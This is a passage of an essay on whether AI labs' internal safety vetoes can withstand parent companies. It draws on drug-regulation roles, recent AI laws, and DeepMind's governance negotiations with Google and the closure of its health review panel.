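Influence that depends on one person's standing lasts only as long as that person stays in the right job. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Hassabis has had an advisory role in the lab's work since becoming chair in August 2026, and that his successor, Kavukcuoglu, has no stand-alone chief executive title.

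The parent's priorities can also change while the insider stays in place. Google's AI Principles of 2018 ruled out work on weapons. Google dropped that exclusion in 2025, and Hassabis, who was still running the lab, co-wrote the post announcing the change. He maintains that the principles themselves have not changed. Outsiders cannot know whether he agreed with the decision or argued against it and lost. A board that refuses to clear a product can leave a written record, but outsiders mostly have to take a lab head's word for any private influence.

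Some influential people at Google have decided that their influence inside the company has limits. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to co-found a research company. Nolan reports that Dean said working outside a public company gave his team room to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Dean was not speaking specifically about safety, and his new company still depends partly on Alphabet, which is a founding investor and will supply its computing power.

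Aghion and Tirole write that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out orders they find offensive, such as orders to cover up a scandal or pollute a river. A researcher with that protection could refuse to work on an unsafe launch, although the parent could still give the work to someone else.

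## The view that an internal veto needs the law behind it

A company that gives its lab the right to refuse a release can usually take that right back, buy it out or wait until the people who care about it have left. Some people conclude that the right has to come from outside the company. A legislature can require a company to appoint someone who can refuse a release, make it illegal to sell the product without that person's approval, and have inspectors check compliance. The parent company then cannot cancel the right by replacing a few directors or renegotiating a contract.

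Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, came to distrust private arrangements while serving on OpenAI's non-profit board, which controlled the company that built and sold the AI. In November 2023 they and two other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to OODA Loop, more than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to quit. Altman quickly returned, and most of the board lost their seats.

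In the Economist article *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They reasoned that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, which had a charitable mission and a non-profit in charge. They also warned that self-regulation without outside oversight "will end up unenforceable", even when everyone means well (quoted in Time, 2024).

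OpenAI's directors had nearly the same rights that DeepMind's founders wanted. They could dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not remove them. They lost anyway, because employees could leave and take much of the company's value with them. A lab's staff can threaten a walkout to put pressure on the parent company, but OpenAI's employees used that threat against the directors responsible for the mission.

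This is only one case, and the dispute was about a chief executive rather than a product. The directors who took over at OpenAI also rejected Toner and McCauley's account of the dispute. A law would not have stopped the staff from resigning. But if they had moved to a rival, a law covering every developer would have applied there too, while OpenAI's charter would not.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a similar argument in September 2025 when it endorsed SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. It said that leading labs already published safety policies voluntarily, but that without a law they might face growing pressure to weaken those policies to compete. Anthropic had some commercial reason to say this, since the bill mostly required what the company already did and would hold its competitors to the same standard. Still, companies rarely say that their own industry's promises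 may not last.

A parent company's financial incentives to break its promises support this view. In the earlier example, a parent stood to gain $3 billion by launching an AI assistant over its lab's objections, and to lose $1 billion in cooperation. Suppose the $3 billion is the profit from a year's head start, earned evenly over the year. If a regulator can get an unapproved product off the market within a month, the head start is worth only $250 million, which is less than the $1 billion loss, so the parent does better to wait. Waiting also costs less when rivals need the same approval, because fewer customers can go elsewhere in the meantime.

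Toner and McCauley asked for regulation in general, and Toner also called in 2024 for outside auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework". Neither proposal would create a legal veto inside the company. Supporters of this view can find a working example of such a veto in the drug industry.

### How drug law does it

Drug companies employ or pay several kinds of internal checker because the law or a regulator expects them to. In an American drug factory, a quality control unit decides whether each batch may go on sale, while in the European Union a named Qualified Person decides. A quality assurance unit checks how a laboratory runs safety studies, such as animal tests, before people receive the drug. During a trial in patients, a data monitoring committee may review the results as they come in.

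| Role | Who pays | Who can dismiss | What it can stop | If the company overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control unit (US) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Any batch, and its ingredients, packaging and labels | Selling the batch is illegal; the regulator can go to court to seize it or stop production |
| Quality assurance unit (US) | The testing laboratory | The laboratory's management | Nothing; it inspects and reports | The regulator can reject the study or disqualify the laboratory |
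| Qualified Person (EU) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, which must tell the regulator at once about an unexpected replacement | Any batch, by not certifying it | The regulator can suspend or revoke the manufacturing licence |
| Data monitoring committee | The company or body running the trial | Usually whoever set it up, under the committee's charter | Nothing by itself; it recommends | The trial may continue, but the regulator can halt it |

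All of them depend on the company for money, and the company can get rid of any of them. The two roles with a veto are protected because the company gains little by getting rid of them.

*Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a regulation in the US government's online code (eCFR), gives a drug manufacturer's quality control unit "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" finished drugs. The unit also approves the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality, and the company must provide adequate laboratories for the unit's tests. The rule doesn't cover who may dismiss the unit's head. But under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug made in violation of the manufacturing rules counts as "adulterated" even if the drug itself has no defect, and shipping it is a crime.

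Companies sometimes bypass their quality units. FDAnews published an inspector's finding that someone outside a company's quality unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream, a local anaesthetic. The same person had approved the batch's manufacturing and test records, and the company's written procedures did not mention the unit's authority to reject batches. The inspector could establish all this from paperwork without showing that the cream was dangerous. That makes a rule about who must sign much easier to enforce than a rule against selling unsafe products.

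European law gives the veto to an individual. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), a company cannot get a licence to make medicines unless it has at least one Qualified Person permanently available. The Qualified Person normally needs a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and two years' experience in licensed drug manufacturing. The company must provide the facilities the job requires. A Qualified Person who neglects these duties can face disciplinary proceedings and suspension, and so has a personal reason to refuse an improper order. However, the directive does not require the Qualified Person to be independent of the company, and a licence holder with the right qualifications can take the role.

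Safety studies get weaker protection. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987) requires a quality assurance unit to be entirely separate from the people running the study it checks. The unit inspects the work, reports problems to management, and signs a statement that goes into the final report. Management must make sure that someone corrects the problems. The unit judges whether the scientists did the study properly and reported it accurately, but it has no say in whether the drug is safe enough to sell, so it would have no grounds to object if a properly run study accurately reported that a drug killed every rat.

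Two details of these rules address problems that any safety lab might have. FDA inspectors can see when the unit inspected a study, but their general right to inspect and copy records does not cover the unit's notes of what it found. This presumably makes it easier for the unit to be frank with management. The rules also let a company drop a testing laboratory that reports unfavorable results, but if the study supports an application to the FDA, the company must tell the agency in writing within 15 working days and give its reasons. The agency that receives this explanation will also decide on the drug. Any obligation the company already had to submit the results still applies.

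A data monitoring committee can have a lot of influence over a clinical trial, but it has no veto. Its members periodically review results that show which patients received the drug, then advise the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, to continue, change or stop it. The sponsor sets up the committee, but the committee is supposed to be independent of the sponsor, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024). McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024) explains that the sponsor makes the final decision to end a trial.

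The committee's influence comes from knowing something the sponsor does not. A sponsor that saw the results early could bias the trial, so it normally avoids seeing which treatment is doing better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if the sponsor has no chance of learning the facts and the committee has a 90 per cent chance, the committee's advice decides the matter 90 per cent of the time. Nobody has arranged anything similar for AI, and doing so would be hard because a company can test its own model whenever it likes.

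US law requires a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). In other cases, the FDA relies on guidance. Its 2024 draft guidance recommends telling the agency about every recommendation a committee makes on a product's safety. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* notes that the draft is not yet in effect, so guidance from 2006 still applies.

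### One rejected batch

Suppose a factory in Ireland makes two million blood-pressure tablets, which the company expects to sell for €400,000. The medicine's marketing licence requires at least 80 per cent of the active ingredient to dissolve within 30 minutes.

The tablets first go into quarantine. Under *Annex 16* (2015), the European Commission's guide to certifying batches, an uncertified batch should stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site. Labels and locked areas, or a computer system that blocks the transfer, can keep it out of stock that is ready for sale.

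The factory's laboratory then tests a sample and finds that only 71 per cent of the ingredient dissolves in time. Investigators trace the fault to a machine that pressed the tablets too hard. The Qualified Person reads the results and the production records before deciding whether to certify the batch.

The Qualified Person has some discretion, but cannot use it to certify these tablets because they failed a registered specification. If a mixer had run for ten minutes too long and the tablets had still met every registered specification, the Qualified Person could have certified them after finding that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy was negligible. The certificate states that every stage of manufacture complied fully with the manufacturing rules and the medicine's licence, so signing it for these tablets would be a false statement.

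The sales director has promised the tablets to a hospital group and wants them shipped. The company could order the Qualified Person to sign, but signing would put that person's career at risk for somebody else's sales target. It could dismiss the Qualified Person, but it would have to tell the regulator immediately, and a replacement would see the same 71 per cent figure. It could ship the tablets without a certificate, but if an inspector noticed, it could lose the licence for a factory that might sell €200 million of medicines a year.

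So the company destroys the batch, or reprocesses and rechecks it if the licence allows. Nobody there has to be unusually brave or public-spirited, because overriding the refusal would gain the company at most €400,000 and could cost it hundreds of times more.

The comparison with AI is limited by the difference in the money at stake. A drug company can lose a €400,000 batch without much damage to its business, but an AI company may release only a few major models a year. A veto that works for a drug batch might not work in a dispute over $3 billion unless the penalties increased with the amount at stake.

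### What AI laws require inside companies

As of late 2026, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all deal with how AI companies manage risk, but none gives an internal reviewer a veto. The nearest American equivalent is a set of conditions that two state attorneys general attached to OpenAI's restructuring, and the conditions bind only OpenAI.

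The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with making biological weapons. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused.

The code asks companies to make specific people responsible for these risks. It suggests that a board committee or an independent body oversee the work, while the heads of research or product manage the risks their own teams create. Another senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the system works. The company must give all these people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. This could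 reduce a safety team's budget dependence, although the company is the first to judge what is adequate.

Companies that sign the code also promise to release a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, but each company makes that judgment itself. A chief risk officer who disagrees can say so, and the code protects people from retaliation for raising concerns, but the company does not legally need the officer's approval to release the model.

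The AI Act has much stronger penalties than the American laws. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to demand that it withdraw a model. For a parent with $400 billion in annual sales, 3 per cent is $12 billion. In the assistant example, an expected penalty of more than $2 billion would deter the parent from overruling its lab, so a $12 billion fine would be enough if the parent put its chance of paying above one in six. But the Commission would have to show that the parent had broken the Act, and overruling a reviewer does not by itself break it.

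California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, how it uses those assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and what internal governance keeps the process working. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report a serious danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass what they learn from it to their officers and directors at least every three months.

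A company could use SB 53 to give some legal force to a veto it had chosen to create. If its published framework required the safety lab's signature before the release of any frontier model, releasing one without it would break the law. This protection would be weak because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which hardly matters to a parent company with billions at stake. The company could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

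New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows SB 53, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report serious safety incidents and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Even under the original version, the company would have judged the risk first, and the state's attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court.

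These laws are also aimed at catastrophes. They would probably not cover the assistant that strangers can trick into sending them money, unless the thefts became enormous, so its testers would have to rely on the company's own rules and on ordinary consumer law.

### Still on the payroll

A reviewer with a legal veto is still not independent of the company, which chose the reviewer and controls their salary and career prospects. Drug law places few limits on these decisions.

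Supporters of legal vetoes can answer that drug law makes dismissal less useful to the company. Dismissing a lab head who has only delay power removes the obstacle to a launch, but if the company dismisses a Qualified Person, the tablets stay in quarantine until another qualified person certifies them and takes on the same legal duties. For an AI lab, the law would need to make release illegal without the reviewer's signature, because protecting the reviewer from dismissal would still leave the parent company free to launch.

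This answer works better against a direct order than against gentle pressure. A factory manager can favour candidates known for being practical, and a Qualified Person can get used to finding deviations negligible. Inspectors might notice a factory that never rejected anything, but a run of slightly generous decisions is hard to tell from good manufacturing. An AI reviewer would have more room to be generous, because much of the evidence would be soft in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and nobody could easily prove that the reviewer should have been more worried.

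Outside auditors of the kind Toner wants would help, because an internal reviewer who expects someone else to check the evidence has less to gain from accommodating the company. The auditors would still need access to the model and to all the test results, including the failures.

### Slow law, uncertain standards

Legislation is slow compared with AI development. For example, the European Commission proposed a reform of the EU's medicines law in 2023, and the European Parliament gave its final approval in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). The European Medicines Agency's page *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period lasting until 2028. An AI law that took five years and specified particular tests would reach companies several generations of models too late.

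IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, written after OpenAI's boardroom crisis, cites this slowness as a reason not to rely on the state. It calls state regulation a "sluggish bureaucracy" and places more hope in corporate governance that can better claim to represent humanity's interests. A more representative board might well make better decisions than four directors did. But if it existed only because the company had agreed to it, the company could withdraw its agreement, which is the weakness Toner and McCauley were trying to fix.

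The drug rules suggest that a law can last if it specifies who decides and leaves the technical tests to documents that are easier to change. The role of Qualified Person dates from a 1975 European directive. It has outlasted major changes in medicine because the person checks each batch against that product's licence, which regulators can update without new legislation. According to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, the reform replaces the 2001 directive but keeps the role and moves the qualification requirements to an annex.

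AI has no equivalent of those licences, and this is a harder problem than slowness. The Qualified Person in Ireland could check how fast a blood-pressure tablet dissolved against a figure that the company had proposed and a regulator had accepted, and the laboratory could measure it. An AI reviewer may have to decide how often a model can follow a stranger's hidden instruction before it is too dangerous to sell, when researchers disagree about both the acceptable rate and how to measure it.

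Even in medicine, the law gives insiders a firm veto only where the standard is clear. A Qualified Person can reject a badly made batch, but would have had no grounds to reject a properly made batch of Vioxx, the painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 over heart attacks and strokes. Drug law leaves dangers in the drug itself mainly to an outside regulator, which decides whether anyone may sell the drug. During a trial, when the evidence is incomplete and people have to weigh harm against benefit, the monitoring committee only advises.

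This is a reason not to copy the Qualified Person role directly into an AI lab. A reviewer with a veto but no agreed standard would have to either decide public policy alone or check the model against limits the company wrote for itself, which it could make easy to pass. The veto would be much more useful if a regulator had to approve the limits first, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires that, and the EU code leaves companies to define their own limits within its general criteria.

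The quality assurance unit is an easier model to copy now. A law could require someone outside the development team to certify, before a release, that the company had run every test its framework promised and reported the results accurately. In the assistant's case, that person could refuse to sign a report that left out the hidden-instruction attack. The company would then have to include the attack in the report, but it could still call the risk acceptable and launch on 1 September.

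## Did DeepMind's negotiated protections hold? 2013 to 2021

DeepMind's founders bargained with Google over safety for about eight years, first as a possible buyer and then as their owner. The sale gave them a signed agreement about AGI, which nobody has publicly invoked. They spent most of the next seven years asking for an independent board and guaranteed funding, and got neither. The only DeepMind arrangement that operated in public view was a review panel for its health business, and DeepMind closed it when Google took over the product the panel was reviewing.

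Most of what outsiders know comes from two journalists. Sebastian Mallaby's account, published in March 2026, is the main source for the talks that followed the sale. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, published in March 2019, describes the terms of the sale and draws on conversations with 25 people, most of them anonymous. Hassabis declined to be interviewed. DeepMind's directors had to sign its company filings and auditors examined the accounts, so the filings are a useful check on how independent the lab was.

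### What the founders got in 2014

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. Facebook offered more money, and Elon Musk also tried to buy DeepMind. The two journalists differ on how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games, while Mallaby puts more weight on the strain of raising money.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* reported that the lab would stay in London and report to Jeff Dean, then a senior fellow at Google, with senior vice president Alan Eustace above him. The normal chain of command therefore ran to Google's managers from the start. But the founders had promises that DeepMind would operate as a separate entity and that its technology would not be used for military purposes, as well as a contract about AGI.

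The wording of the military promise is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was an enforceable term or an informal understanding between the people who negotiated it. It did not stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models years later.

The contract was called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. An unnamed person familiar with the deal told Hodson that senior London barristers drafted it and that both sides signed it in the year before the sale. It gives an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that technology is created. A second source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the public has neither its text nor confirmation of whether it is still in force.

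If that description is accurate, the agreement went further than a veto, because control of the technology would also include deciding who in the company could use it and for what. But it applied only to AGI, so it gave the founders no say over anything DeepMind built between 2013 and 2021.

It is also hard to see who could enforce it. Companies House, the British register of companies, received notice on 3 February 2014 that Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg, the third founder, were no longer directors. Founders often leave the legal board after a sale but keep running the business, as these three did, but formal authority over the company now belonged to its owner. The register currently lists Alphabet, and since November 2019 an intermediate company called DeepMind Holdings, as holding at least 75 per cent of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors.

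DeepMind's share structure also offered no protection. According to the company's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, it had issued a single share, owned by DeepMind Holdings. There was no second class of share for an independent guardian to hold.

Any protection therefore has to come from the contract. A contract between Google and DeepMind alone would be weak, because Google controls both parties. It would be much stronger if the founders had signed in their own names, or if it let members of the Ethics Board enforce it in court themselves. Senior barristers would almost certainly have noticed this problem and probably tried to fix it, but whether they succeeded is unknown.

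### The board meeting at SpaceX

In August 2015 DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and explained its plans to attendees including Musk and Reid Hoffman. That December, OpenAI launched as a rival lab, with Musk as a co-founder and Hoffman as a donor. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that the two men had come as trusted guests and then used what they heard against him.

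Musk's conflict of interest was visible beforehand. He had wanted DeepMind, lost it to Google, and was still bitter about it a year later. An obvious remedy is to bar overseers from owning, funding or founding a competitor while they serve and for some years afterward. In 2015, such a rule would have made it harder for DeepMind to find overseers. Few people outside the labs took AGI seriously at the time, and those who did and were rich or eminent enough to stand up to Google tended to have plans of their own.

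The meeting went wrong before the board had ruled on anything, so it is poor evidence of whether outsiders could have restrained Google, but better evidence of how hard it is to choose them. It must also have weakened the founders' case inside the company, since any Google executive could now ask why outsiders should see the plans again. The meeting makes Hassabis's later doubts about governance structures easier to understand.

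### Project Mario

Alphabet became Google's parent company in 2015 to hold several fairly separate businesses. DeepMind's founders tried to make the lab more separate than any of them, an effort known inside the lab as Project Mario.

The plan included the 3-3-3 board, on which the independent members would usually have decided any dispute. In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that precedes the contract and seldom binds anyone to complete the deal. Pichai, who ran Google, objected to separating AI from Google's products, and the parties never reached a final agreement.

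The founders also planned to raise $5 billion elsewhere to make DeepMind independent of Google. Hoffman, who had been at SpaceX and had then helped to fund OpenAI, pledged $1 billion.

The pledge gave the founders some leverage, though less than its size suggests. Investors could fund a new company and hire DeepMind's researchers, but they could not buy DeepMind unless Alphabet agreed to sell. Hodson's sources described an arrangement that stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, but nothing public indicates that the founders could take it with them if they left.

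DeepMind's founders wanted it to become a "global interest company" that would serve the world at large as well as its investors. British law has no such category, so the label's meaning would have depended on what the founders and Alphabet wrote into the company's constitution and what rights they gave others to enforce it.

By 2018 a second term sheet proposed $15 billion of funding over ten years, a major concession from a parent that already owned the lab, but this deal also collapsed. If an outsider could have enforced it, DeepMind's funding would have been safe for most of a decade even if the lab refused to clear a product.

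The founders also lost their best-placed ally. Hodson described Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then Alphabet's chief executive, as a sympathiser and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. In December 2019 Page stepped down, and Pichai, who had objected in 2016, replaced him as head of the whole group.

Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. By contrast, the founders reportedly all had seats in 2014 on the board that would control AGI, and Project Mario would have given them a third of the seats on a new board.

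Alphabet had little reason to hurry the negotiations. Without a deal it kept full control of DeepMind, and it lost little beyond legal fees and some goodwill with each year of talks. Meanwhile, DeepMind was becoming far more expensive to run, so the amount any outside investor would have needed to provide grew every year.

### How long could DeepMind have lasted alone?

In 2017, by Hodson's figures, DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. Its costs were therefore about £336 million, and its income covered roughly a sixth of them. The bills were for services such as software that helped cool Google's data centres. One Google employee told Hodson that this work was largely meant to let DeepMind claim some value within Alphabet.

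Later filings record how quickly the costs grew.

| Year | Revenue | Staff and related costs | Total costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54m | £200m | about £336m | £282m loss |
| 2018 | £103m | £398m | about £573m | £470m loss |
| 2019 | £266m | £468m | about £742m | £477m loss |
| 2021 | £1,365m | £969m | £1,254m | £102m profit |
| 2022 | £1,081m | £595m | £1,010m | £61m profit |

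The 2018 figures come from BNN Bloomberg, which reports a slightly higher 2017 loss of £302 million. The 2019 revenue and loss come from Thomson (2020), *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, and the staff costs come from The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. The last two rows are from DeepMind's own accounts. Total costs for the first three years are approximate because they are calculated as revenue plus the loss.

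Loans from the owner covered much of the gap. At the end of 2018 DeepMind had £1.04 billion of debt falling due within a year, £883 million of it owed to its owner. A parent owed that much can get its way by asking for its money back, without dismissing anyone. Google instead waived a loan of £1.1 billion in 2019, which DeepMind's accounts now record as an "irrevocable, non-refundable and unconditional" contribution from its owners.

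That gift took away one means of pressure, but Google kept another because DeepMind still relied on short-term assurances of funding. In its 2018 accounts DeepMind relied on a written assurance of financial support for at least another year, and it got a new one the next year. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2022 relied on Google's promise of support for at least twelve months, and the 2024 report of the same title contains the same promise. Such assurances are routine in the accounts of subsidiaries, and nobody has suggested that Google threatened to withhold one, but they guaranteed support for a much shorter period than the ten years in the 2018 term sheet.

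DeepMind's profits from 2021 reflect the Alphabet group's internal pricing rather than independence. DeepMind bills other companies in the group for its costs plus a margin, which was about 9 per cent of costs in 2021. If it had spent twice as much on the same terms, it would have reported twice the profit, as long as Alphabet agreed to the bill.

The 2022 accounts also show that DeepMind owned very little. Other Alphabet companies employed its entire workforce. Its IT equipment had a book value of about £1,000, so nearly all the computing power behind its research must have belonged to someone else. It placed its spare cash in a pool run for the Alphabet group. No founder was a director, and managers sent information about the business to Alphabet's board, which shared it with DeepMind's own directors. Legally, DeepMind had little to spin out except contracts and whatever intellectual property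 it held.

These figures allow an estimate of how long the lab could have survived on its own. At the end of 2021, eight months after the talks ended, others owed DeepMind £764 million due within a year, and it owed £450 million. The difference, £314 million, would have covered about three months of spending at that year's rate, but only if Alphabet cooperated. Companies in the group owed £623 million of the £764 million, and DeepMind owed other group companies £441 million, repayable on demand. If they had demanded their money and refused to pay what they owed, DeepMind would have been insolvent immediately.

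With Hoffman's backing, DeepMind could have lasted about four years on $5 billion (about £3.8 billion), assuming it received the full sum at the start of 2018 and its 2020 costs fell between those of 2019 and 2021. Hoffman's own $1 billion would have lasted a little over a year. The $15 billion from Alphabet in the second term sheet works out at roughly £1.15 billion a year, close to what DeepMind spent in 2021 and 2022, so on paper the sum was about right. The filings cover only the British company, and an independent lab might have paid much more for its computing.

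Four years would have been long enough to find new investors, and OpenAI and Anthropic later raised far more than $5 billion. So DeepMind could probably have become independent, but it would have depended on those investors for money instead of on Alphabet.

DeepMind's main asset was its employees, who could leave. It had about 1,000 of them in 2019, and Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft wanted to hire many of them. Hodson thought that Hassabis held considerable power over Alphabet as long as he kept their loyalty. But he also reported that this power was weakened because the founders and early employees were approaching the date when they could leave with all the money due to them from the sale. A source said that Alphabet had pushed the founders' date back by two years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth about £100 million. Hodson did not think money would decide what Hassabis did,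 but it may have influenced others more.

Google seems to have respected DeepMind's research freedom throughout. Hodson wrote in 2019 that it still had not interfered much. DeepMind had this freedom while depending almost entirely on Google for money, which suggests that a parent company's restraint over research doesn't show what it would let a lab block.

### DeepMind Health and its reviewers

DeepMind started a health division under Suleyman in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses when a patient's test results pointed to acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys with few early symptoms. The alerts came from a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula, not AI, and the app's risks lay mostly in the handling of patients' records. The information commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, later found that one of DeepMind's partner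 hospitals had handled patient data unlawfully.

Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel to watch over DeepMind Health's work. The panel's first report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017) lists nine members, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Mike Bracken, former head of the British government's digital service. In a post about that report, DeepMind (2017) said it had picked people "who could be angry and critical" and had given them full access.

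The panel's powers were unusual for a private company. According to the second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could hire any outside expert at DeepMind's expense. They used this power to commission a legal opinion on the use of patient data. DeepMind asked only that they publish a report every year.

On the ladder of safety powers, the reviewers had the right to warn in its fullest form. They could see everything and tell anyone what they found, but they could not delay a release.

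Bracken resigned in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. They said he had asked Suleyman to give the members the powers and accountability of non-executive directors, and that Suleyman had scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this.

Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who chaired the panel, defended the design to Hodson as "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because members owed DeepMind no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. He had a point, since directors have a vote but must usually keep the company's secrets, and a company may worry more about a reviewer who can go to the newspapers than about a director who is outvoted in private. Bracken's version would also have been vulnerable, because DeepMind's owner could have removed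 the new directors. But they would have had to be told of a decision before it was made, and could have recorded their objections.

The panel's June 2018 report rightly examined DeepMind Health's business model and its relationship with Alphabet. *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (Digital Health, 2018) reported that the reviewers wanted the company to explain how it made its money. They also worried that DeepMind might one day use its access to data to "drive monopolistic profits" for Alphabet. In DeepMind's reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the panel's "robust challenges" made the company better.

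Five months later Google took over Streams. It announced a new division, Google Health, on 8 November 2018, and on 13 November *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. Hodson found from freedom of information requests that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. In 2016 Suleyman had written that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind answered that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, and that making Streams a Google service did not mean Google could use the data in its other products.

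The reviewers' job disappeared along with the unit. Research Professional News reported that DeepMind would wind the panel up.

### Two readings of the panel's closure

DeepMind gave a practical reason, saying in a statement carried by MacSurfer that the panel was "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and so was unlikely to suit a global effort. Several facts fit this explanation. The reviewers were mostly figures from British medicine and public life, chosen to examine work with British hospitals. The founders put their names to the announcement and called it a major milestone. The Verge (2018) reported that only the team working on commercial applications moved to Google, while research projects, such as those on eye disease and breast cancer, stayed with DeepMind. On this reading, the voluntary panel ended naturally when the work it reviewed changed hands.

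Critics found the timing revealing. The public's main fear had always been that Google would take over DeepMind Health, and the panel closed just as it did. Sam Smith of the privacy group MedConfidential told The Verge that DeepMind's promise not to give data to Google "didn't cover Alphabet giving all of DeepMind Health to Google". Julia Powles, a legal scholar, told Murgia in *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* that the promise was "meaningless without a contractual back-up".

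The first reading may well be right about why Streams was moved. It needed more staff and money than a research lab could easily provide, and there is no evidence that anyone moved it to silence the reviewers. But if British reviewers were wrong for a global product, Google could have appointed international ones, and DeepMind's statement gave no sign that it would.

Whatever the motives were, the critics have the better case on the question of power. Alphabet moved the product to a part of the group where the panel had no role, without needing to argue with the panel or break any of its rules. It could have avoided a formal veto in the same way if the veto had covered only DeepMind Health's releases.

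This was less clearly a defeat for the lab. Hodson thought DeepMind seemed to have had little warning, and he reported anger among the health staff. But DeepMind told him that "we all agreed" the merger made sense. If Suleyman wanted the move, the panel failed to bind the lab's own management, and the episode is a warning about founders as well as parent companies. If he did not want it, a founder was unable to keep a public promise he had made less than three years earlier.

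The hospitals had more power than the reviewers because they had contracts. Google needed their consent to take over the existing agreements, and the transfer became official only on 18 September 2019, ten months after the announcement, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind health team officially joins Google Health* (2019). It is not certain that getting consent caused the delay. But unlike the reviewers, each hospital could refuse to let its own agreement pass to Google, whether or not it sided with DeepMind.

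### What disclosure would settle

Alphabet could clear up most of the uncertainty about the Review Agreement by publishing it. The signature page would matter most. If only Google and DeepMind signed, and nobody else can enforce the agreement, it has probably given DeepMind very little protection since the day of the sale. If the founders or the board's members can take Google to court, DeepMind may still have stronger protection than anything it asked for later.

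Publication would also show how the Ethics Board gets its members. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and later joined Microsoft. Hassabis is no longer the lab's chief executive, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). If the founders hold their seats personally, Suleyman may have a say over Google's AGI while working for a competitor. If the seats come with particular jobs, Alphabet can choose the board's members by deciding who fills those jobs.

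A third thing to look for is the definition of AGI and who decides when a system meets it. The agreement might also cover only technology that DeepMind created, which would matter a great deal now that its researchers build models with people from Google's other AI team.

The 2018 term sheet would show what Alphabet was willing to give up, which matters because the remedy depends on why the deal broke down. If the obstacle was money, a richer or more patient parent might have signed, and other labs could reasonably try again. If Alphabet agreed to the $15 billion and refused only to give independent directors the deciding votes, that would support Suleyman's view that companies resist outside power as such.

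Knowing when Google and DeepMind first discussed the Streams transfer, and when someone told the review panel, would be enough to judge the process. If the reviewers heard before the decision was final, they had a chance to object and the process was better than it looked.

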